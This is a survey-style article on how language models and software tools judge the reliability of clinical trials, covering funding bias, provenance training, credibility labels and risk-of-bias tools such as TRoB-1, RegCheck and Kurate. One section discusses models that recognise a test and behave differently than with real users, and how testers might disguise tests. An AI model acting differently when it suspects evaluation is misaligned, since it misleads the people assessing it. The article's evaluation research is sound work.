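Suppose half of all sponsored trials are unbiased, while in the other half bias turns 50% of unfavourable results into favourable ones. On average, a quarter of unfavourable results become favourable, as in the first example, so a reader who knows only the sponsor should still use a factor of 2.1. But the correct factor is 4 for a trial known to be unbiased and 1.5 for one known to be biased. A model that worked out from the protocol that a trial was unbiased would be right to answer 80%, but would be marked wrong on a test where the correct answer was set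 at 68%.

Removing trials with financial conflicts of interest changes the conclusions of some real meta-analyses but not others. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Drug Trials With Financial Conflict of Interests*, recalculated Cochrane meta-analyses without the trials that had industry funding or authors with industry ties. The conclusion about effectiveness changed in five of the meta-analyses, or 13%. In four of the five, a significant benefit became non-significant. This can happen simply because fewer trials remain, so even 13% may overstate the effect of the conflicts.

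In some fields, the average discount for industry funding might even have the wrong sign. Macleod (2014), in *Some Salt with Your Statin, Professor?*, discusses a study by Lisa Bero and colleagues in which industry-funded animal experiments on statins found smaller benefits than other experiments did. But that study, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, also reports that the experimenters' conclusions favoured the drug more often with industry funding (18 of 19 experiments) than without it (21 of 28). A model that applied the usual discount to the measured effects would therefore make its estimates less accurate, though more caution about the conclusions of industry-funded experimenters might still be justified.

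One solution is to apply the average only when the report names the funder but gives no protocol, registration or other information that would reveal bias, since the average is then the best available answer. As the report gives more information, the tester should accept a wider range of answers and require only that the discount shrinks when the new information is reassuring. Another solution is to score the model on many real trials where the truth is known, such as the antidepressant trials, using a proper scoring rule that would reward it for identifying the unbiased ones. Using both would help, because testers can isolate the effect of one feature with invented trials and use real ones to check whether reacting to that feature makes the model more accurate.

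### Models that recognise the test or the paper

Testing with real trials raises the same memory problem that Fezzi found with cancer trials, because a model that remembers how a drug turned out can answer correctly without weighing the report. Asking the model for a probability before showing it any results partly checks for this. In EDB-Bio, before seeing any evidence, the classifier gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% in genetics, compared with about 50% for the genes that cancer cells need. A tester could exclude trials for which the model's first answer is suspiciously accurate, or use only trials that reported after the model's training cutoff.

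Invented drugs avoid this problem but make the test easier to recognise. A model might recognise a short report with a prominent funding line as an experiment on bias and give it less weight than it would with a real user. Imran and colleagues warn that models which draw better inferences from subtle cues will also be more likely to notice when they are being tested. The tester could make recognition less likely by putting the funding statement where journals normally print it, changing several irrelevant details along with the important one, and mixing the reports with ordinary requests to summarise a paper or compare two treatments. If the discount is much larger in the obvious version of the test than in the disguised one, the smaller figure better indicates how the model treats sponsored trials in normal use.

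## Can training make models sensitive to provenance?

Ordinary training does not directly reward a language model for discounting unreliable sources. It rewards the model for predicting each next word of its training text, whether or not the text is true. If one paper reports that a tablet relieves pain and another reports that it does nothing, the model does best by predicting both accurately. Knowing who funded a paper could help it predict the text, since a company's paper is more likely to favour the company's drug, but the model could learn this pattern without learning what to conclude about the drug.

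Training text also often omits its source or gives it too late to help the model predict the content. Web pages usually enter the training data without their addresses, and a paper's funding statement often comes after the results.

Models learn something about sources, but they make little use of it. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, the newest of them GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a news site gave a different figure, and asked again. When two sites made the same claim, the models changed their answer more for the more reliable site only 51% to 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Larger and newer models did no better.

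When asked, the models rated the sites moderately well (their ratings correlated with published ones at 0.41). But even when they gave a rating first, the size of their changes correlated with their own ratings at only 0.46. That figure may overstate the relationship, since a model might rate a site lower just because its claim looks wrong.

Some models mishandle a source's reliability even when the prompt states it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a Gemma and a Qwen model moved towards a predictor's answer even though the prompt said the predictor was right 0% of the time. Models also differ in how much a source's stated reliability affects them. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that a Gemma model adopted a source's wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the prompt called the source 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time at 90%. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 7.4% and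 9.6%. GPT-5.4 may have been right to ignore the source if it was already sure of the answer.

### Adding the source to the training text

One remedy is to show the model where each document comes from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. They left the names out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. They trained models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. A 1.6-billion-parameter model did as well on ten general tests as a standard model trained on 50% more text.

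The names also affected the model's answers. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7% with no name before each question, 60.9% with a trivia site's name and 53.6% with the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model may have learned that the trivia site is more accurate, or only that its pages look more like test questions.

Training was just as efficient when Gao and colleagues replaced every name with a random string. The benefit therefore came from showing the model which pages belong together and did not depend on familiar names like Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues think the model may have learned from the pages themselves which groups were more useful, but they also suggest that it may only have organised the text better, without learning anything about quality. They did not test which source the model follows when two disagree.

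Later work disagrees about which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses sped up training, while labels for topic and quality made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality and topic labels also help if they are detailed enough. A yes-or-no label for company funding would be very coarse, so naming the sponsor might work better. But both studies measured how quickly models learned in general, and neither tested whether the models discounted weak sources.

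Labels can also help people trace an answer to its source. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), each training document has an identifier, and the model learns to give the identifier of the document that supports its answer. A program could then look up who funded that document, although this would not make the model give the document less weight.

### Learning which sources were right

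The best evidence that training can teach a model to discount a source comes from an artificial experiment. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases and trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model, on statements linking the aliases to the people. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. The training data also included separate questions and answers about the aliases, which always agreed with the statements that had the reliable tag and never with those that had the unreliable one. For example, if a statement with the reliable tag gave "xyz" as Cleopatra's alias, an answer might be that xyz was a queen.

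The researchers then trained the model on new statements with both tags, but with no questions and answers to confirm or contradict them. When they asked about the new aliases without mentioning the tags, the model's answers matched statements with the reliable tag more often than those with the other tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was larger in bigger ones.

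Krasheninnikov and colleagues have a partial explanation. Each training example changes the model's parameters slightly. Statements with the reliable tag produced changes more similar to those from the matching questions and answers, so learning such a statement also improved the model's answers. The researchers don't know what causes this similarity.

Sponsorship would be much harder to learn than these tags, for three reasons. First, the tags were perfect guides to reliability, while company funding is a much weaker one. When the researchers made the tags uninformative, the model stopped distinguishing between them. Second, the model needs text that reveals who was right. Later trials and regulators' reviews sometimes provide this, but not for a trial whose results never became public. Third, the effect was weak or absent when the tag came at the end of the statement, and papers often name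 their funders at the end.

A model can learn to rely too heavily on a source. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false statements with the reliable tag more readily than true ones with the unreliable tag. This resembles the preference for famous journals and universities described earlier. On one test, the model did even better with statements whose tag it had never seen, which the researchers could not explain. If the same happened with sponsors, a model would readily accept a new company's claims. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also warn that false claims could make a source seem reliable if they are common and support one another.

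As of December 2026, nobody appears to have shown this effect with real sources in ordinary training data. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) describes a more direct method for models that receive advice from other models. Through reinforcement learning, the model learns to summarise each adviser's past reliability before it sees the current question or advice. Before reading a company's latest paper, a similar system could study the company's past trials and how well later evidence supported them.

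### Training models to use credibility labels

A retrieval system could label each document's credibility and leave the model to act on the label, but instructions alone are not enough to make it do so. *The SMeL Test* (2025) instructed models to ignore an unreliable source, but that source still influenced 29% of GPT-4o's summaries and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's when the reliable source was Reuters.

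In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained three small models to use credibility labels. They labelled each document in a set of training questions as high, medium or low in credibility. They then gave GPT-3.5 the correct answer to each question and had it write an explanation that referred to the labels. The three models learned to produce such explanations.

They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the news, where three quarters of the articles were fake. With labels in the prompt, Llama 2 7B answered 21% of the questions correctly before training and 44% after. But a control model trained on the same questions without labels or explanations reached 38%, so most of the gain came from training on the questions alone. Training with labels and explanations helped more when the problem was outdated articles rather than fake ones, with 83% correct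 compared with 59% for the control.

A search program assigned the training labels according to how well each document matched the question, so they did not measure credibility in the usual sense. Pages that a company writes to match common questions, as described earlier, would get high ratings. Pan and colleagues also tried ideal labels, which rated a document high only if it supported the correct answer. These raised the 7B model's accuracy by an average of 14.4 percentage points on three datasets, but no real system could assign them without already knowing the answer.

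In *CrAM*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) used credibility scores without training the model. They changed its attention, the mechanism that controls how much the model draws on each part of its input, so that low-scoring documents had less influence. The table shows the percentage of trivia questions answered correctly when every score was right.

| Documents and method | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5 7B |
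|---|---|---|---|
| Four accurate documents | 62.5 | 64.3 | 55.3 |
| One false document added, no scores | 28.0 | 36.8 | 25.0 |
| One false document added, scores in the prompt | 23.1 | 53.5 | 27.4 |
| One false document added, attention changed | 59.9 | 64.4 | 52.9 |

A single false document roughly halved accuracy, and changing the model's attention restored almost all of the loss. The test was somewhat easy, because some of the false documents revealed the correct answer by denying it. The method also did better than Pan and colleagues' trained 13B model, again with perfect scores.

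When nobody knows which documents are sound, a system has to estimate their credibility. In *CrEst*, Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave higher scores to documents that agreed with most of the others. They acknowledge that this method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, which they expect to be rare. Publication bias creates this kind of problem. In the earlier example of ten trials, the only published failure would disagree with the other published trials and get the lowest score, although four unpublished trials agreed with it.

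*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes a system that takes a vote among sources, weighted by their reliability. The designer chooses what counts as a source. If each sponsor counted as one source, ten papers sponsored by the same company would share a single vote.

A simpler option is to set the weights by hand. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's score for matching the question by a weight for its type of source. For example, a match of 0.9 from a source weighted 0.5 would score 0.45 and rank below a match of 0.6 from a source weighted 0.9, which would score 0.54. On 120 health documents, the share of good results among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The method works only if a document's type shows that it is weak, so a biased company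 trial in a leading journal would get the same weight as any other paper there.

Weights based on the source, whether estimated or set by hand, stay the same whatever result a document reports. They are therefore unsuitable for company funding, because they discount results unfavourable to the company as much as favourable ones.

### Training on reviewers' ratings

A model can instead learn to appraise trials from reviewers' published ratings. Li and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, on 4,321 risk-of-bias (RoB 1) ratings from 199 reviews of lung disease, diabetes and high blood pressure. In November 2026 they published a test of the resulting system, TRoB-1, on 161 ratings from 24 newer trials, a quarter of them in other fields.

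A clinician selects the passage relevant to an item, such as blinding. TRoB-1 outputs a suggested rating with an exact quotation from the passage, and software checks that the quotation appears there. The clinician then accepts or changes the rating. Two clinicians did this separately for every item, and the table shows how often the ratings matched those of two experienced reviewers.

| Ratings | Passages from clinician 1 | Passages from clinician 2 |
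|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 before training | 60.2% | 52.2% |
| TRoB-1 | 73.9% | 73.3% |
| TRoB-1 after the clinician's check | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| "Low risk" every time | 68.3% | 68.3% |

Training clearly helped, but TRoB-1 was only five or six points more accurate than always answering "low risk". It was more useful than that small margin suggests, because it found 15 or 16 of the 27 high-risk items, depending on the clinician's passages, and rated only one or two of the other high-risk items as low risk.

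The test can't show whether TRoB-1 recognises bad randomisation, because the reviewers rated none of the 48 items on randomisation and allocation concealment as high risk. Twelve of the high-risk items concerned the blinding of patients and staff, where words such as "double-blind" or "open-label" often reveal the answer.

One clinician corrected 13 of TRoB-1's errors and the other corrected 18, and neither changed a correct rating to a wrong one. But Li and colleagues did not test the clinicians without the tool, so it is unclear how much TRoB-1 contributed to their final scores. The clinicians' final ratings agreed 77% of the time. The two experienced reviewers, who worked without the tool, agreed 93% of the time before discussing their differences. The clinicians sometimes selected different passages, which also changed TRoB-1's ratings.

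The whole process took about 20 minutes per trial, compared with 40 to 45 for the experienced reviewers. One clinician spent 330 of 455 minutes looking for passages, so a system that found them reliably could save much more time.

Li and colleagues left out selective reporting because judging it requires comparing the trial's report with its protocol or registry entry. They also cite evidence that most of Cochrane's own ratings on this item are wrong, so a model trained on those ratings would learn the errors.

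### Optimising the instructions

Another approach keeps the model unchanged and uses rated examples to improve its prompt. In *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025) did this with a program called GEPA, using 30 examples for each RoB 1 item. GEPA tests a prompt, has a second model analyse the mistakes and suggest new wording, and keeps the versions that work best.

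The researchers compared the optimised prompts with three hand-written ones from earlier studies, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 100 trials. With the optimised prompts, the model was right 79% of the time on random sequence generation and 78% on selective reporting, 30 to 40 percentage points better than with the best hand-written prompt. On missing data it was right 39% of the time, compared with 55% to 68% with the hand-written prompts. The optimised prompts required explicit numbers in the text, and the model had no access to the flow diagrams where papers often report how many patients dropped out.

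The comparison was probably unfair to the hand-written prompts. Two of them let the model answer "probably yes", which Li, Mathrani and Susnjak counted as "unclear risk". Lai, Ge and colleagues, who wrote one of these prompts, had rated risk only as low or high, so some answers they would have counted as correct became errors.

The result on selective reporting is also weaker than it looks. The published reviews had rated 89 of the 100 trials low risk on this item, so answering "low" every time would have beaten the optimised prompt by 11 points. Claude's kappa was close to zero, although Li, Mathrani and Susnjak argue that accuracy is the better measure when ratings are this uneven.

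### Appraising a trial or matching the reviewers?

A model that learns from reviewers' ratings may pick up their quirks as well as their skill. In *RoBIn*, Dias, Moreira and Comba (2024) trained an earlier model on Cochrane's ratings, and it separated low-risk trials from the rest with an AUROC of 0.83. They also list a 2016 comparison in which a program matched Cochrane's ratings 74% of the time and a human reviewer matched them 81% of the time. If a model matched the ratings much more often than another reviewer could, it would probably be copying the original reviewers' quirks.

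A model may also learn to look for stock phrases. GEPA's prompts included instructions to look for explicit details, so the models often answered "unclear" where the published reviewers had accepted a vaguer description. One paper mentioned "pre-labelled envelopes" but did not say whether they were sealed, opaque or numbered. The published reviewers rated it "low risk", while the model answered "unclear". Li, Mathrani and Susnjak agreed with the model's rating.

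Asking for these details is reasonable, but it makes the rating depend on how well the authors write. A careless trial can pass if its authors use the expected words, while a careful trial that is poorly described fails. This could favour companies, which can afford experienced medical writers.

Researchers could test for this by varying the wording of a trial report separately from the facts. One version could keep "double-blind" but add that the tablets tasted different and most patients guessed which one they had. Another could omit "double-blind" but describe identical tablets and a secure code. A model that bases its ratings on the facts about blinding would rate the first version worse than the second. Running the test before and after training would show whether training made the model rely more on the phrase. Neither the TRoB-1 paper nor the GEPA paper reports such a test.

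Training could also reward a model for being right about the treatment rather than for agreeing with reviewers, much as Igoe and colleagues trained Ibis0 on the results of experiments it had not seen. Large later trials could provide the answers, though they are far fewer than published ratings.

### Does the skill carry over when nobody asks for it?

No published study appears to have trained a model to appraise trials and then checked whether its ordinary answers about treatments improved. GEPA's prompts could not improve those answers, because they do not change the model and work only when someone uses them. TRoB-1's developers tested only its ratings.

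The related evidence is mixed. Pan and colleagues trained models with labels based on a document's relevance, and the models could then use new labels based on its age or source. But the labels were always in the prompt. Without such a reminder, models may not use what they know. In other tests, models recognised spin but did not allow for it, and they did not apply what they knew about the news sites that Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate.

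Pythia's answers changed without any mention of reliability, perhaps because its training included ordinary questions whose answers showed which statements were true. This suggests that training for provenance should include ordinary questions, such as "How well does this drug work?", and reward answers that allow for the trial's funder and flaws. A model trained only on risk-of-bias forms may learn to fill them in well without considering bias when it answers ordinary questions.

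Researchers could measure the effect by testing a model on the matched pairs of trial reports described earlier, both before and after training. Ashkinaze and colleagues have released about 280,000 questions for training on sources in general, but they have not yet trained a model on them.

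## What do tools that look beyond the published paper add?

A person or model that reads only the published paper cannot tell that the researchers dropped an outcome or changed their plan. uniAKTUELL's *Transparency in clinical trials*, an interview with the psychologist Jamie Cummins of the University of Bern, explains outcome switching with a hypothetical registered trial of a new therapy for depression. The therapy has no effect on depression, but the patients who received it have less anxiety, and the researchers write the paper as if they had always planned to study anxiety. A model that reads only the paper will conclude that the trial succeeded. If it also reads the registry entry, it can see that the therapy failed on the outcome the researchers had originally planned to test.

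The effect on anxiety may be real. But if researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless therapy, on average one will be statistically significant by chance, and a reader who doesn't know about the other 19 can't allow for this.

Several kinds of record can supply information missing from the published paper. A registry entry gives the planned outcomes, sample size and start date, and a protocol usually adds the planned analysis. Funding records may list a sponsor that the paper omits. Journals publish retractions and expressions of concern after the paper, so an older copy won't contain them.

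Cummins mentions two analyses of how often papers depart from their plans. One found deviations in 87% of 67 trial papers in leading medical journals. The other found that 62% of 122 papers had added, changed or omitted at least one primary outcome. Reviewers often don't check for such changes. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, cite a 2013 survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had examined a trial's registry information in the previous two years.

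Many trials also have no plan registered in advance to check. *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, by Cristea, Naudet and colleagues, cites an estimate that only 21% of trials published between 2005 and 2017 were registered before they began. A registry entry written after the results are in could list only the outcomes that came out well.

### Checks that need only the paper

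Most earlier tools read one paper at a time. RobotReviewer (2016) rates a trial report's risk of bias and extracts the text that supports each rating. *ROBOTO2* (Hevia, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for RoB 2, in which a language model suggests answers and a person corrects them. On 276 children's trials, users replaced 42.4% of the answers that GPT-3.5 suggested. Newer models did better in a separate test on 245 trials, but the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 0.71 out of 1.

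Two other tools check a paper's arithmetic. Statcheck recalculates p-values from the reported test statistics. If a paper reports a z-value of 1.50 with p = 0.03, statcheck will flag it, because the correct p-value is 0.13. GRIM tests whether a reported average is possible. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.45 is possible and 3.47 is not. With 100 or more people, every average with two decimal places is possible, so GRIM can't detect errors. Both tools follow fixed rules and need no language model. The depression trial with the switched outcome would pass both, because its numbers for anxiety are correct.

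### Comparing a paper with its registration

RegCheck compares a paper with its registration. The user supplies both documents and chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or primary outcome. A search program finds the most relevant passages in each document, and a language model uses them to label each item "deviation", "no deviation" or "insufficient evidence", with quotations that the user can check. By default, the model handles each item in a separate call, so that a mistake about one does not influence the next.

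Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. The registry entry gives the primary outcome as the change in HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, after 24 weeks. The paper instead reports the share of patients whose HbA1c was below 7.0%. This is harder to notice than a switch from depression to anxiety, because both outcomes use the same blood test at the same time point. But the researchers could have tried several cut-offs and reported the one that favoured the drug.

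RegCheck also flags that the trial enrolled 212 people instead of the planned 300. Slow recruitment could explain the shortfall, so a person has to decide whether it matters.

RegCheck returns "insufficient evidence" for the trial's registered secondary outcome, a change in body weight, because its search found no mention of that outcome in the paper. This is sensible, since the result could be in a supplement, but an outcome the researchers dropped can get the same verdict as one the software failed to find. Using RegCheck to look for missing outcomes therefore requires following up these verdicts as well as the deviations.

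Cummins told uniAKTUELL that the search step rules out invented text because it only copies passages from the documents. The model can still misjudge those passages, and the search can miss the relevant one. As of July 2026, RegCheck had no published accuracy figures. Its developers say it seems generally very accurate, but they call this impression anecdotal and advise users to verify everything. They plan to test whether RegCheck agrees with people as often as people agree with one another, and whether it finds errors planted in artificial papers.

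### Checking whether a trial can be trusted

A trial can have an excellent design on paper and still have fabricated data. Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* gives the example of ivermectin, which some people promoted as a treatment for severe COVID-19. Some of the trials in systematic reviews of the drug were not authentic, and later high-quality trials suggested little or no benefit. INSPECT-SR, a checklist of 21 questions, helps reviewers look for such problems in notices published after the paper, the conduct of the study, its text and figures, and its results.

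*Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments* (Markovic, Indukuri and colleagues, 2026) describes INSPECT-AI, a tool that automates four of the 21 checks. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracts the registration number and recruitment dates from the paper, and other software looks up the registry entry, retractions and public comments. The tool then uses fixed rules to suggest an answer, for example that there is a concern if the researchers registered the trial after they began recruiting. A reviewer sees the suggestion and the evidence, then accepts or changes the answer.

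The table covers 514 answers from a pilot with 13 volunteers and from the project's own experts. The last column counts papers that more than one person assessed.

| Question | Reviewer's answer matched the tool's | Reviewers agreed with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Has the journal retracted the paper? | 118 of 129 (91%) | 15 of 18 papers |
| Is there another notice, such as an expression of concern? | 122 of 127 (96%) | 16 of 19 papers |
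| Do the team's other studies raise concerns? | 108 of 128 (84%) | 17 of 18 papers |
| Is the registration late or missing? | 96 of 130 (74%) | 8 of 18 papers |

Overall, the reviewers' answers matched the tool's 444 times (86%), but the reviewers had already seen its suggestions, so this doesn't measure accuracy. Reviewers gave conflicting answers about whether a journal had retracted the paper for three of 18 papers, though this should be a matter of fact. Markovic and colleagues suspect that some reviewers accepted the tool's answer instead of checking the publisher's website, as they were supposed to under the guidance. The tool can't get through many publishers' firewalls, so it relies on the paper itself and a database of retractions that may be incomplete.

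Reviewers disagreed most about registration, probably because they had to judge whether the dates were compatible with good practice. They agreed so little that the 34 mismatches with the tool on this question can't all be counted as the tool's errors.

Some mismatches were clearly errors by the tool. In one case, it flagged an author because a computer engineer with the same name was in the retraction database. Such mistakes could damage an innocent researcher's reputation if nobody verified them. The tool's checks cost less than ten cents for each additional paper.

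### How Kurate appraises a paper

*Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes a broader four-step system that combines many of these checks and applies them to thousands of papers.

1. **Collecting documents.** Software with fixed rules extracts the paper's text, tables, funding statement and registration number. It then adds whatever it can find of the registry entry, protocol, funding records, retractions, corrections and public comments. It stores each document separately so that later steps can compare them.
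2. **Extracting facts.** Language-model agents find information that takes some interpretation, such as which outcome was primary, how many patients dropped out, and who had a conflict of interest. They must link each fact to a passage or mark it as unavailable.
3. **Scoring.** Kurate scores the paper on statistical power, causal identification (whether the design can show cause and effect), preregistration, selective reporting, measurement, advance planning of the analysis, transparency, and funding and conflicts of interest. It combines the eight scores into a number from 0 to 1 and a grade from A to F.
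4. **Deciding on use.** Kurate separately checks for nine serious problems, including compromised randomisation and switched outcomes, and labels the paper "include", "flag" or "exclude". A flagged paper can still count as evidence, but with a caveat or after a person has checked it.

One of the nine checks is whether the comparator was appropriate, so it could detect a problem that RoB 2 would miss, like the one in the rofecoxib trial.

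Vowels and Cummins use SPRINT, a large trial of blood pressure targets, to show how the grades work. Kurate gave it 0.92 and an A. The trial was registered 11 days before it started, and its registered main outcomes matched those in the paper. SPRINT lost some points on causal identification because the paper did not make clear whether staff could foresee the next assignment. It also lost a few on funding and conflicts of interest because, although a public body paid for the trial, the paper referred readers to separate forms for the authors' interests.

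### How accurate is the information Kurate extracts?

Vowels and Cummins tested Kurate on 60 documents in which experts had marked the relevant passages. Kurate extracted 221 of 242 items correctly from 30 trial protocols (91%) and 294 of 370 from 30 papers reporting results (79%). Its AC1, a measure of agreement, was 0.94 for protocols and 0.81 for results. Across 119 questions, a single human expert averaged 0.89 and an earlier automated system using GPT-5 averaged 0.80. Kurate answered only nine questions about protocols and 15 about results, so its questions may have been easier.

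| Item | Protocols | Papers reporting results |
|---|---|---|
| What the treatment was | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| How the outcome was defined | 24 of 30 | 26 of 29 |
| How the sample size was justified | 26 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Who funded the study | 17 of 28 | 22 of 27 |
| Confidence intervals | – | 19 of 30 |

Kurate named the correct funder in 61% of protocols and 81% of papers reporting results. In four of the 11 protocols it got wrong, it had found the correct funder but chose another candidate. A system that discounts company-funded trials would need to identify funders more reliably than this, or it would discount some independent trials and miss some company-funded ones.

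The figures for outcomes matter most for detecting a switch, because Kurate has to read the outcome correctly in both the plan and the paper. If errors in the two documents were independent, it would do so for about 72% of trials (0.80 × 0.90). The comparison should be easier when the plan comes from a registry, which stores outcomes in separate fields, but this test did not include registry entries.

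The test covers only extraction. Nobody has checked Kurate's grades or its decisions to exclude papers against expert judgement, and Vowels and Cummins say that no suitable set of expert ratings exists. They also have not tested whether Kurate gives the same paper the same grade twice. Vowels works at the company Kivira Health, and he and Cummins do not say whether it owns Kurate. Cummins also developed RegCheck. An evaluation by people with no stake in the system would be more convincing.

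### One grade or several judgements?

Vowels and Cummins ran Kurate on 4,347 papers, of which 3,913 reported randomised trials. The table shows how its grades compare with its decisions.

| Grade | Include | Flag | Exclude | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 137 | 72 | 280 |
| B | 100 | 456 | 378 | 934 |
| C | 44 | 606 | 775 | 1,425 |
| D | 10 | 570 | 891 | 1,471 |
| E or F | 0 | 66 | 171 | 237 |
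| All | 225 | 1,835 | 2,287 | 4,347 |

Kurate excluded about a quarter of the papers it had graded A. This happens because a weighted total lets strengths in some areas make up for a serious flaw in another. Under Kurate's published formula, a paper with the worst possible score for selective reporting and perfect scores for everything else would get 0.85, which is still an A, though in practice a trial that switched its outcome would probably lose points for preregistration too. Kurate uses a separate check for serious problems to catch such papers, much as RoB 2 bases its overall rating on the worst domain.

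Funding has even less effect on the grade. Going from the worst to the best score for funding and conflicts of interest raises the total by only 0.04, while most grades span 0.17. SPRINT would have kept its A with the worst possible funding score. None of the nine serious problems concerns funding either. Kurate therefore avoids dismissing sound trials because a company funded them, but readers who see only the grade learn almost nothing about who paid for the trial.

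A single grade also can't always distinguish a weak study from a poorly documented one. When Kurate can't score a dimension, it counts that dimension as neutral and marks the grade as provisional. A paper with neutral scores on every dimension would get 0.5, the lowest score that earns a C, so a C can mean that the trial was mediocre or that Kurate found few documents. The share of papers graded A to C rose from 4.3% of those published before 2000 to 71.0% of those published since 2020. Vowels and Cummins caution that part of this rise may be because registrations and protocols have become more available.

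A grade is still useful for sorting thousands of papers, and Kurate lets users set a minimum grade for a search. Separate judgements are better for weighing a particular trial, because how much to discount its result depends on the problem. A switched outcome is a reason to doubt a favourable result, while a small sample makes any result less certain. RegCheck gives no overall score. Kurate shows its eight scores and the evidence for each, so a user or another model can ignore the grade and weigh the scores differently.

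The exclusions should be checked as carefully as the grades. Selective reporting contributed to 1,358 of the 2,287 exclusions, more than any other problem. Kurate often misread outcomes in the extraction test, so some of these exclusions may be mistakes. The papers are also not a random sample, since Vowels and Cummins chose from freely available ones and began with drugs for depression. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate what share of medical research is unreliable.

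### Trials that have no paper

RegCheck, INSPECT-AI and Kurate all start from a paper and then look at other documents. They can reveal that a published trial switched its outcome, but they won't find a trial that the researchers never published. In the earlier example of ten trials, Kurate could appraise the six published ones perfectly and still miss the other four.

To find unpublished trials, a tool would have to start from the registry, list every trial of the drug, and look for the results of each. The list alone would be useful. If a registry lists ten completed trials and a search finds papers for only six, a reader knows how many results are missing without having to infer it from the pattern of published effects, as with statistical corrections. But the registry would not always include the missing results, and it would omit any trials that nobody registered.

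### What review organisations require

Flemyng (2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish systematic reviews. Reviewers may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They remain responsible for the result, and a person must oversee the tool. *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) still referred Cochrane's authors to this position in June 2026.

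Reviewers must declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, including a risk-of-bias or GRADE rating. They should report:

- the tool's name and version, and when they used it;
- what they used it for;
- evidence that it is accurate enough for this review;
- its limitations and how these could affect the results;
- who funded the tool, and any interest the reviewers have in it.

Reviewers would find it hard to meet the requirement for evidence with Kurate's grades or RegCheck's verdicts, since neither has a published test of accuracy. They could still use either tool to find passages that they then check themselves. According to guidance that Cochrane quotes, each AI system within a larger tool also needs its own assessment. By that rule, Kurate's extraction results can't justify relying on its decisions to exclude papers.

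RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), the guidance behind the joint position, has a 2026 edition. Cochrane reproduces its five categories for AI output: acceptable for use, acceptable once a person has checked it, acceptable if the reviewers test the tool within their own review, suitable only for exploring ideas or as a supplement, and not acceptable. The category depends on the task as well as the tool. For example, reviewers may use an AI agent to explore the literature early on but should not use one for the formal search.

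To test a risk-of-bias tool within the review, two reviewers could rate a sample of the trials without seeing the tool's answers, then compare their ratings with the tool's. INSPECT-AI's pilot suggests that people sometimes accept a suggestion without checking it, so a person's approval of a rating after seeing the tool's suggestion is weak evidence that the rating is right. Human oversight can still work well, as when two clinicians corrected some of TRoB-1's errors and introduced none.

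Cochrane is also testing AI tools itself. It chose two commercial products, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and expected results in the latter part of 2026. It will stop using a tool that misses performance thresholds set in advance. Cochrane says these thresholds cover screening, data extraction and usability, so a good result would not show that either product can judge a trial's risk of bias.
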